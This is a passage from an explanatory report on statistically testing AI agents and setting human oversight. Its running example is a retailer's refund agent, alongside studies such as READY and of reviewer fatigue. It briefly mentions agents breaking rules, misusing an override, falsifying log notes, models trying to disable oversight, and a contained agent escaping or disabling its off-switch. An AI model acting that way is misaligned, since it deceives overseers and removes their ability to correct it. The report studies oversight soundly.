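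Another approach is to extrapolate from near-failures, in which the agent completes some of the steps that lead to a disaster. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. In the worst case consistent with this record at 97.5% confidence, the agent has about a 9% chance of completing each step. Its chance of completing all four is then about 6 in 100,000 (0.088⁴).

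The implications for real use depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If it has to start over, it can make up to 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress, the limit is 10. A thief who can save a half-finished fraud and resume it later is therefore much more dangerous than one who must start over.

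The calculation assumes that the agent has no other route to the disaster and is never more likely to complete a step in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that their test doesn't check whether success rates carry over to real use. The calculation can also be wrong when steps share a cause. For two steps that each succeed 10% of the time, multiplying gives a 1% chance that the agent completes both. If the same outdated policy document makes both succeed, the actual chance is 10%.

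A design limit can reduce the number of tests needed by making some failures impossible. Suppose the payment software returns money only to the card that paid for the order, except in the 1% of refunds where that card has expired. The agent can pay the wrong card only in that 1%. To keep such errors below one in 300,000 refunds overall, the retailer has to show a rate below one in 3,000 among refunds for expired cards. That takes about 9,000 tests without an error instead of 900,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies the same arithmetic to programs, using mathematical proof to rule out failures for some of their inputs.

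The saving depends on the payment software working and on expired cards staying rare. If the share of expired cards rose to 5%, the same tests would support only one error in 60,000. Even a mathematical proof covers only a description of the system, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the description may not match the system itself. They report that British nuclear guidance at the time did not let anyone assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good the argument.

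Records of past operation can also support a reliability claim. If 50,000 past refunds included no payment to the wrong card, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.006% on the rate of such payments. This holds only if the agent and its work have stayed the same and someone would have noticed a wrong payment. Refunds that reviewers approved are especially hard to interpret. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* explains that if reviewers were rejecting the bad ones, a clean record reflects their work and doesn't show how the agent would do without them.

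Experience with similar products is even weaker evidence. If a company's last ten agents all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. That figure assumes the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A long good record can also end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

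### Errors in the grading

Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and wrote that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They added that as tests become easier to run, confidence depends more on whether the test software and the method of judging its results are trustworthy.

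For an agent, the judge is often a program or another language model. If it misses a share *m* of real failures and wrongly fails a share *f* of correct cases, the testers will see:

measured failure rate = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If the grader misses 20% of failures, 375 cases with no reported failures support an upper limit of about 1% on the agent's failure rate, rather than the 0.8% that a perfect grader would support. If it misses half, the limit is about 1.6%. A grader can also wrongly fail correct work. If it does so in 0.5% of cases, it would report about 15 failures in 3,000 correct refunds, so even a flawless agent would appear to miss a target of 0.1%.

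Such errors can affect much of a test. Rabanser and colleagues left out nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks because of them. If the expected answer is wrong, an automatic check can fail an agent that does the right thing and pass one that gives the same wrong answer.

Checking the failures a grader reports won't uncover the ones it missed. The retailer should also have employees grade a random sample of passes, and should test the grader on refunds known to be wrong. Even if the grader catches 100 out of 100 of these, it could still miss up to 3% of similar errors. It may also miss one kind of error every time. A grader that checks the amount but not the card will pass every refund of the right amount sent to a stranger, no matter how many cases are run.

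## Choosing the oversight level from the test results

Employees who check a random tenth of the agent's refunds will see about a tenth of the wrong ones, but they may see most of the wrong ones if they check the tenth that the agent is most likely to get wrong. The amount of oversight an agent needs therefore depends on its failure rate and on whether anyone can predict which cases it will get wrong.

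Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), which Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, is a method for choosing which cases people should review. It comes from Scale AI, which sells businesses AI agents, as well as testing and oversight for them. The company gains if customers decide that ordinary benchmarks aren't enough. But its testbed is open, so other organisations can repeat the calculations on their own work. In *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu promise versions for more industries, including financial services.

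### READY step by step

The deployer first defines success. Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous, and states its confidence. An audit succeeds if the answer matches the reference answer.

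The deployer then lists the oversight policies it is willing to use. In the audits, each policy was a confidence threshold. The system would accept the agent's answer if its confidence reached the threshold, and otherwise a clinician would review it. The agent finishes its work before the system applies the threshold, so the testers could run each case once and try every threshold on the saved results.

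This shortcut fails if people step in halfway through a task, because they change what the agent does next. It would work if an employee only approved or rejected the refund agent's final proposal. If employees also answer the agent's questions along the way, the retailer has to run or simulate the agent under each policy.

Next, the deployer finds the cheapest policy that meets its reliability target on a set of development cases. If every review costs the same:

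cost per case = cost of running the agent + share reviewed × cost of a review

At the retailer's prices of $0.40 per run and $2 per approval, reviewing 30% of cases would cost $1.00 per case and reviewing 39% would cost $1.18. The cheapest policy that meets the target is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.

Finally, the deployer freezes that policy and checks it on held-out cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it fails and the deployer adjusts the threshold, the deployer needs fresh cases for the next test, because the new threshold would partly fit chance results in the old ones.

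Chatrath and colleagues applied this process to 16 agents on 750 audits, using half to choose each policy and half to check it. They set the target at 76%, which is low for medical work, but the agents on their own were right in only 66% to 76% of the development cases.

### Calculating the reliability of agent and reviewers together

The reliability of the combined system is:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

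Here *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases, and *h* is the success rate among the cases that people review. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* was 90%.

Claude Sonnet 5's policy sent 29.6% of the held-out audits to review and accepted the other 70.4%, of which about 83.7% were right:

*R* = 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

GPT-5.4 was about as accurate without help, at 72.8% against 72.5% for Sonnet 5. But its policy had to send 39.2% of audits to review, and only about 78% of those it accepted were right:

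*R* = 0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.90 = 0.828

Both agents qualified, but a hospital using GPT-5.4 would have to review 96 more audits in every 1,000 than one using Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed less review because it had better discrimination, meaning its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the 16 agents, accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated, so a deployer can't infer one from the other. The two models also ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference.

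Both policies overshot the 76% target, so the comparison depends partly on which thresholds were available. If an agent states only a few different confidence levels, there are only a few places to set a threshold. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had better discrimination, yet its policy sent 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. The nearest threshold available for Qwen gave 87.4% reliability, far above the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets. Sonnet 5 keeps its lead on that comparison. To reach an estimated 80% reliability, it needed review of 12.0% of the held-out cases, while GPT-5.4 needed 29.3%.

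Cases can also be chosen for review by the type of answer, not just by stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tried a policy that sent every "missing data" or "ambiguous" answer to review and applied the confidence threshold only to the rest. It needed slightly less review on average than the threshold alone (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The "missing data" and "ambiguous" answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no answers. They still prefer the confidence threshold, because the other policy would keep sending such answers to review even if they became reliable. The retailer can try both kinds of rule on its development cases.

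### Why some policies did not qualify

GLM-5.2's results show why an average above the target isn't enough. Its policy sent only 10.9% of audits to review and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower confidence bound was 72.5%, so the policy did not qualify. Even with perfect reviewers it would not have qualified, because they would have seen too few cases to raise the bound to the target. If GLM-5.2's true reliability with this policy is 76.2%, showing that it exceeds 76% would take on the order of 100,000 cases, so reviewing more of its work would be much easier.

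Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five distinct values, and the only threshold that met the development target sent every case to review. That policy qualified at 90%, the assumed success rate of the reviewers. But under it people check all of the agent's work, so a deployer should compare the share of cases reviewed for each agent as well as which agents qualify.

GLM-5.2 failed even though Chatrath and colleagues had built in a safety margin. For the target of 76%, a policy had to reach 81% on the development cases. The margin is necessary because the policy with the least review that seems to meet a target often did well on those cases by chance, and its results tend to be worse on new ones. Across 31 targets and all 16 agents, 95% of policies qualified with the margin, but only 46% did without it. The 95% includes policies that reviewed everything, so it overstates how often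 the agents could work unreviewed. A larger margin also requires more review. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 percentage points to qualify, which would have raised its share of reviewed cases from 10.9% to 32.0%.

The published bounds are slightly too optimistic because they treat the share of accepted cases as exact. That share would vary in another sample, and the method, as Chatrath and colleagues describe it, requires a bound that allows for this variation. The effect is small in this experiment because accepted and reviewed cases have similar success rates.

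### How much depends on the reviewers

No clinician reviewed any audits in this experiment, so the reviewers' 90% accuracy is an assumption. No agent's accepted answers were right more than 90% of the time, so no policy could be more accurate than sending every case to the reviewers. At an accuracy target of 85%, every agent's policy sent more than 90% of cases to review.

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with different success rates for the reviewers. When reviewers succeed 90% of the time, the share of cases sent to them averages 53% over all the targets. The average rises to 76% if they succeed 80% of the time, and falls to 39% if they never make a mistake. Better reviewers therefore reduce the amount of review needed, as better agents do.

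READY also reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify. For the 76% target, this was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital could test whether its clinicians reach these rates. The test should use cases the agent was unsure about, since those are probably harder than average and clinicians may do worse on them.

The formula also treats *h* as fixed however many cases the reviewers receive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) challenges this assumption by modelling reviewers who tire and start to approve actions without much thought. In the model, safety rises with the share of actions sent to review up to a point and then falls. Suppose reviewers get 95% of cases right when they see 30% of the agent's work, but only 80% when they see 60% of it. Suppose also that the accepted cases succeed 88% of the time under the lighter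 policy and 92% under the heavier one:

lighter review: *R* = 0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.90

heavier review: *R* = 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.85

The heavier policy requires twice as many reviews and is less reliable. The study did not involve real reviewers, so it doesn't show at what point adding reviews starts to reduce reliability. But a retailer that responds to a poor test result by requiring more approvals should check that its employees can keep up.

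### Limiting errors in the work nobody checks

A target for *R* allows good reviewers to compensate for a poor agent. About 16% of the answers that Sonnet 5's policy accepted without a clinician reading them were wrong, which would be about 115 wrong answers in 1,000 audits. A deployer mainly worried about unreviewed mistakes needs to limit them directly.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, set such a limit when they tested a system that answers questions about companies' financial reports. They allowed errors in at most 5% of the answers released without human review. In their system, one model writes an answer and a stronger one scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer, up to ten times in all. A policy sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. If no attempt reaches that score,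 the question goes to a human expert.

Cho and Sun compared 30 policies, pairing each of three score thresholds with one to ten attempts. Testing each policy separately, with a 10% chance that a bad one passes by luck, would approve three policies on average if all 30 were bad. They therefore used a stricter test that keeps the chance of approving even one bad policy to at most 10%. From the approved policies, they chose the one that released the most answers.

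With 1,000 checked answers, the method released only 2.5% of new answers on average, because it approved no policy in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it released 24.2%. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A simpler rule, which released an answer after several high scores in a row, either broke the 5% limit or released no more than 1.3% of answers.

The 5,000 checks represent judgements by human experts, but Cho and Sun took the correct answers from a public benchmark and corrected its grading. The experiment therefore shows how many judgements the method needs, but it does not test how accurately experts would make them.

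Whether 5,000 checks are worth the cost depends mostly on how many cases the business handles. At $2 each, the checks would cost $10,000. If the business can then skip review for 24% of its cases, it saves an average of about $0.48 per case and recovers the cost after roughly 21,000 cases. That would take about two days for a retailer that handles 10,000 cases a day and about seven months for a shop that handles 100 a day.

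A better agent also needs fewer checks. In Cho and Sun's simulations, 600 checks were usually enough when the true error rate was five percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was only one point below. Halving that gap means about four times as many checks are needed, so a deployer whose agent barely meets its limit may do better to improve the agent than to keep testing it.

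A policy can also fail to be approved because there is too little evidence. On a set of harder questions, Cho and Sun's best policy had an error rate of about 1.5%, well under the 5% limit, but 800 checks were not enough to approve it in any of 30 trials. With a limit of 10%, it was approved in 22 of the 30. A deployer in this position should collect more evidence before concluding that the agent is bad.

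### What an average cannot settle

Both methods count failures regardless of how serious they are, so a refund that is $2 too large counts the same as $200 sent to a stranger.

READY has an optional limit on severity. The deployer puts a cost on each failure and limits the average cost in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. Suppose that out of 1,000 refunds, one loses $5,000, nine lose $10 each and the rest lose nothing. The average loss is only about $5, but the average over the worst ten refunds is $509. Few tests fall into this group, so the worst 1% of 375 cases is fewer than four. If there are too few to support a conclusion, Chatrath and colleagues say the deployer should report insufficient evidence and leave the limit as it is.

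The formula gives the same credit for a mistake that a reviewer corrects before payment as for one the reviewer notices the next morning, when the payment can't be reversed. For card payments, the retailer should therefore count a reviewed refund as a success only if the review came before the payment.

Bad propensity results are the hardest to fit into an average. A deployer can define success so that a correct result doesn't count if the agent broke a rule to get it, and this definition can matter as much as the choice of model. When Chatrath and colleagues counted an audit as failed if the agent's procedure had serious faults, which occurred in about 22% of runs, the average share sent to review rose from 53% to 70%. Sonnet 5's share rose to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's to 46.9%, so the difference between them shrank by nearly half.

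Even a strict definition won't reveal misconduct that occurs only in rare situations. If the courier's system is down in one complaint in 500, an agent that breaks the rules whenever this happens loses only 0.2 percentage points of reliability. Dishonesty can also make human review less effective, because requiring more approvals helps little when the notes in the log are false, unless employees can see the courier's own records.

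### Turning results into permissions

A deployer can avoid these problems by deciding on oversight separately for each action the agent can take. Anthropic, for example, already lets users allow Claude to read their calendar at any time but require it to ask before sending an invitation. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends recording such decisions in an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", which is meant to connect a company's delegation policy to the limits its systems enforce.

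For each action, the retailer should start with the worst result its tests found. If even one failure would be intolerable, or if the agent has misused the tool in a propensity test, the retailer should remove the permission or have software block the harmful cases. If the failures are tolerable but too frequent, employees should approve the action first, as long as they can recognise the mistakes. The agent can act alone if the upper limit on its failure rate is within the error budget. If a dangerous permission is essential to the job and nobody can control its use, the retailer shouldn't deploy the agent.

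Bousetouane's scheme sorts agents into "blocked", "not ready", "ready with caveats" and "ready", and it does not allow release if evidence on a required subject is missing. The retailer can apply the same principle to single actions by withholding permission for any action that nobody has tested.

The table applies these rules to the refund agent. The test results are invented, on the assumption that the retailer has collected enough separate complaints to test each action.

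| Action | Test result | If it goes wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | No errors in 3,000 cases | Little harm | No approval |
| Give store credit up to $50 | 30 small errors in 3,000 cases | The retailer can cancel the credit | No approval; an employee checks a sample every evening |
| Refund up to $100 to the original card | 12 small errors in 3,000 cases | The money is hard to recover | No approval; software caps the total per order and per hour |
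| Refund $100 to $200 to the original card | 4 wrong amounts in 375 cases | A larger sum is hard to recover | An employee approves before payment |
| Refund to a different card | 3 of 100 attacks redirected the money | The money is probably lost | Permission removed; an employee makes the payment |
| Settle a dispute about possible fraud | Right in 60% of cases | The retailer pays a thief or wrongs a customer | The agent gathers the records; an employee decides |
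| Use the managers' override | Broke the rule in 6 of 150 runs | Other controls stop working | Access removed |
| Edit customer records | Not tested | Unknown | No permission |

The second and third rows depend on the error budget. With 95% confidence for each, the failure rate is below about 1.4% for store credit and 0.65% for small card refunds. If the agent gives 1,000 credits and 5,000 small refunds a day, it would make at most about 14 credit errors and 32 refund errors, 46 in total. The retailer accepts 50 small errors a day, so the agent can handle both actions alone. If business grew by a fifth, the same test results would no longer be good enough to allow this.

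For refunds of $100 to $200, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is about 2.4%. At 300 such refunds a day, the agent could make about seven errors. If the retailer accepts only one error a day, its employees must catch about 86% of them. The retailer should test whether they do before it relies on the approval step.

Refunds to a different card are a small part of the work, mostly for customers whose cards have expired. The retailer could keep this permission and run thousands more tests, but having an employee handle these refunds is simpler and also blocks the attack. Removing the override is an even easier choice, because the agent sometimes misuses it and doesn't need it to do its job.

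Some organisations would want stricter rules for payments. IMDA advises requiring approval for irreversible actions. If the retailer interpreted that to include every payment, an employee would have to approve 5,000 small refunds a day and would probably stop reading them carefully. The retailer could instead offer store credit automatically and require approval whenever a customer asks for money.

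Approval can also cover a whole plan. Anthropic found that users sometimes tune out repeated requests when a task needs dozens of actions, so its coding agent can show the user a plan to edit and approve before work starts. This suits long tasks with many harmless steps, though the user may not foresee that a step will cause harm. If an employee approves a plan to refund $150, the payment software should still reject any other amount.

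### Whether test results can justify full autonomy

Under the decisions in the table, the agent makes thousands of payments a day that nobody approves. Some researchers argue that developers should never build fully autonomous agents, whatever the tests show. Their disagreement with those who rely on tests is partly about what full autonomy means.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The paper places such agents at the top of a scale on which people give up more control at each level. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between fixed paths, chooses a tool and its settings, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At every level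 below the top, developers determine what code the agent can use. The refund agent is below the top level even when it issues refunds without approval, because it can use only the tools that the retailer gives it.

Mitchell and colleagues compared these levels by reviewing research, news and companies' descriptions of their products. For 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, they asked how the benefits and risks change as autonomy increases. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Below the top level, a developer can, for example, block an agent from contacting outsiders, but a top-level agent, which writes and runs its own code, may find a way around the block that its developers never considered. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered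 the error by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, which is hard to accept because they also expect agents to become more helpful as autonomy rises and suggest that very autonomous agents might find new solutions to environmental problems. The case against full autonomy must be that the risks outweigh such benefits, but Mitchell and colleagues measured neither. The false alarm is also a better argument for checking several independent sources than for human approval in general, because a person who saw only the faulty screen might have believed it.

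Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. They discuss the objection that developers now test models thoroughly before release. OpenAI, for example, had more than 100 outside experts look for weaknesses in GPT-4o. They welcome such testing but argue that it doesn't guarantee safety, citing experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight when strongly pushed towards a goal. They similarly object that a moral argument for autonomous weapons that "reliably adhere to the laws of war" doesn't explain how anyone would verify that they do.

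Neither tests nor human reviewers can guarantee that an agent won't make mistakes, so deployers usually have to compare its likely mistakes with those of the people who would otherwise do or check the work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* strengthens the case for this comparison, because if reviewers tire, requiring approval for everything could make the system less safe. Cho and Sun show that a deployer can release some work unchecked and still have statistical evidence that errors stay within a limit.

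This reply supports partial delegation, which Mitchell and colleagues also accept, since they favour semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. In both READY and Cho and Sun's method, people choose the task, set the limit and handle the cases that the policy doesn't release. Neither experiment tested an agent that could change those arrangements.

Adewumi and colleagues make some arguments that don't depend on test results. They want people to stay involved even where full automation would be possible and profitable, because this protects jobs and gives workers time to learn new skills. They also reject setting any date after which full autonomy would be acceptable. Critics reply that human involvement slows progress, and that societies can deal with lost jobs through retraining and social insurance. A lower error rate wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what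 people should do for a living.

The limits of statistical testing support the case against full autonomy for agents that can choose their own goals or create their own tools. A measured failure rate applies only to cases like those in the test. Nobody can draw a representative sample of the tasks an agent will later invent, so even a perfect record on today's tasks wouldn't give an upper limit on its future failures.

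Containment could make an exception possible. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed computer with no network connection might count as fully autonomous on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top. But the agent can't go beyond its constraints unless it escapes, so it doesn't seem to meet their written definition of full autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar but narrower exception for contained agents. If testers try to make the agent escape and fail, that is useful evidence, but one real escape could let the agent disable the controls that would have caught the next mistake.

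Letting the retailer's agent pay small refunds without approval saves thousands of reviews a day, but letting it change its own payment cap or disable its off-switch would save almost none. That is too little benefit to justify the risk, so the retailer should keep the cap and the off-switch out of the agent's reach even if the agent passes every test.

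## Testing the people who oversee the agent

Employees approve the agent's refunds of $100 to $200, and to stay within the retailer's error budget they must catch about 86% of the wrong ones. Tests of the agent can't show whether employees will catch that many, and Chatrath and colleagues only assumed the 90% success rate they gave their reviewers. So the retailer also has to test its employees before release.

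In the error-budget formula, the number of harmful errors depends on both the agent's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 5% of actions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them, 2% of actions go through with an error. If fatigue lowers detection to 30%, that rises to 3.5%, so customers experience 75% more mistakes even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

### Planting known errors

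In the test, employees review proposed refunds on the screen they will use at work. Most proposals are correct, but testers plant known errors among them, such as a wrong amount or a claim that the policy excludes. The best errors to plant are ones the agent made in its own tests, along with the explanations it gave, because invented errors may be easier to spot. No refund should be paid if an employee approves a planted error.

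Testers record how many planted errors each employee catches, how many correct refunds the employee rejects, how long each case takes, and whether the employee's corrections are right. Wrongly rejected refunds matter because an employee who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong and employees catch 30 of them. If they also reject 5% of the correct refunds, about 48 customers are denied refunds they were owed.

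As with agents, a small test of people proves little. If employees catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the exact binomial method supports a detection rate of only about 80%, below the 86% the retailer needs. Catching 92 of 100 would be just enough. This calculation treats the errors as independent, so testers should spread the planted errors across everyone who will do the job and look at each person's results separately.

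Planted errors should also be rare, or employees will learn to expect them. At one error in every 50 cases, a test with 100 errors needs 5,000 cases, about 17 days' worth of these refunds. A shorter test with more frequent errors would take less work, but it would measure a level of alertness that employees won't sustain on the job.

Testers then repeat the exercise at the expected workload. If each refund takes two minutes to check, 300 refunds take ten hours, so an employee would have to hurry to finish them in one shift. The test should run at the real pace for a whole shift so testers can compare the first hour with the last. If each employee will oversee several agents, the test should include the same number of agents and moments when two of them need attention at once.

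In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm oversee three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a ticket price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much the multitasking contributed to the errors.

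### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks missed. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

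Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. They went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. In two more cases, they fixed the defect by reading and editing the code. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The retailer's testers should record where each check stops, because an employee who never opens the order needs different help from one who opens it and misreads it.

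Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so testers should report a detection rate for each kind of error. Skill at the underlying work seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants were more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Testers should still plant some errors after long runs of correct work.

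A much larger experiment found an even lower detection rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of sessions. Early in a session they caught about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught only about 5%.

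Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can affect someone's very first case. Approval fatigue builds up as people answer many requests and stop paying attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but rest alone wouldn't solve the problem, because even the fresh testers missed five commands in six. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these approvals with an AI check. The testers were also not working on their own code. Employees who are responsible for their employer's money may well do better, which is another reason for the retailer to test its own.

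### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers can catch an agent's errors, but they can also overrule it when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

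The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding them lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and together they were 69% accurate. In another experiment with the same design, the task was to classify pictures of birds. The AI was 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

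The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people had to choose between fixed options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Approving a refund is a choice between fixed options, the kind of task on which combinations did worse.

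These experiments predate today's agents, and they measured overall performance rather than protection against rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop a rare $5,000 mistake. The retailer can make the same three-way comparison on its past complaints. If the agent alone does better than employees alone, the agent should ask employees only about things they judge better than it does, such as whether a photograph shows real damage.

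Reviewers may also improve if they find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along. When participants received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the data are also consistent with no difference. When participants received explanations without the answers, the combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

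Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also improved after seeing their results halfway through, fixing 28% of hidden defects before and 51% after. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant reported checking harder after suspecting a trap. Feedback takes little effort, so it is still worth trying. The retailer can train employees on one set of planted errors, show them what they missed, and test them on another set.

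### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. They first argue that testing before release cannot replace supervision while the agent works. An agent is useful because it can find its own way through unfamiliar tasks, so nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions in advance. Thorough tests of long tasks also cost more than most deployers can afford.

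But they think current agents make such supervision very hard. An agent produces plans, tool requests and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and its user is often doing other work at the same time. The user also practises the task less and slowly loses the skill needed to judge the agent's work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that discourage checking.

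Mitchell and colleagues are right that no set of test cases covers everything an agent will meet, but their own evidence gives reasons to doubt that a person watching the agent will catch what the tests missed. Their case for lasting harm is less certain, because some of the evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and they present the training loop as a possibility. Critics might also reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust.

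If they are right, a test of fresh employees before release will overestimate how many errors the same people catch six months later. The retailer should therefore keep planting occasional errors after release, with software that cancels the payment if an employee approves one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers who miss errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also want overseers to regularly do some of the work without AI, so the retailer's employees would decide some complaints from scratch.

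The opposing concern is that agents do too much for people to review. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale". *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues for automated review at OpenAI because coding agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly. If the retailer spent 30 seconds reviewing each of its agent's 10,000 daily actions, the reviews would take 83 hours a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* adds that attackers can flood reviewers with requests to tire them out.

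Mitchell and colleagues don't ask people to approve every step either. They would reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement and group related actions into one review. The two sides disagree more about how far automated checks can replace human review. Mitchell and colleagues think better tools are necessary but can't make up for tired or badly placed reviewers.

### Fewer and clearer requests

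Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take single actions, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests they think harder about plans, although plans may also need changing more often. Tencent's coding agent makes fewer requests by matching them to risk. It doesn't need permission to read files, and permission to edit files lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but a suspicious variation of it triggers a new request.

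Standing permissions can become too broad. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about 48% of active users of its agent's command-line version had rules that let the agent run practically any code. The retailer should therefore have a manager decide which refunds no longer need approval, rather than the person who is tired of approving them.

IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear and leave out long logs. For high-risk actions, it suggests that reviewers write down their reasons before they decide. But a clearer display doesn't guarantee better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. The 12 participants took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 on the ordinary display. Their accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they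 accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements, some of them mistaken, may have reassured participants.

In an earlier study by the same team, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of those steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed. The retailer's approval screen should therefore show the facts the refund depends on, such as the price paid and the courier's own record, before the agent's account of what it did. Testers can compare two versions of the screen by planting the same errors in both.

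### Override rates and response times

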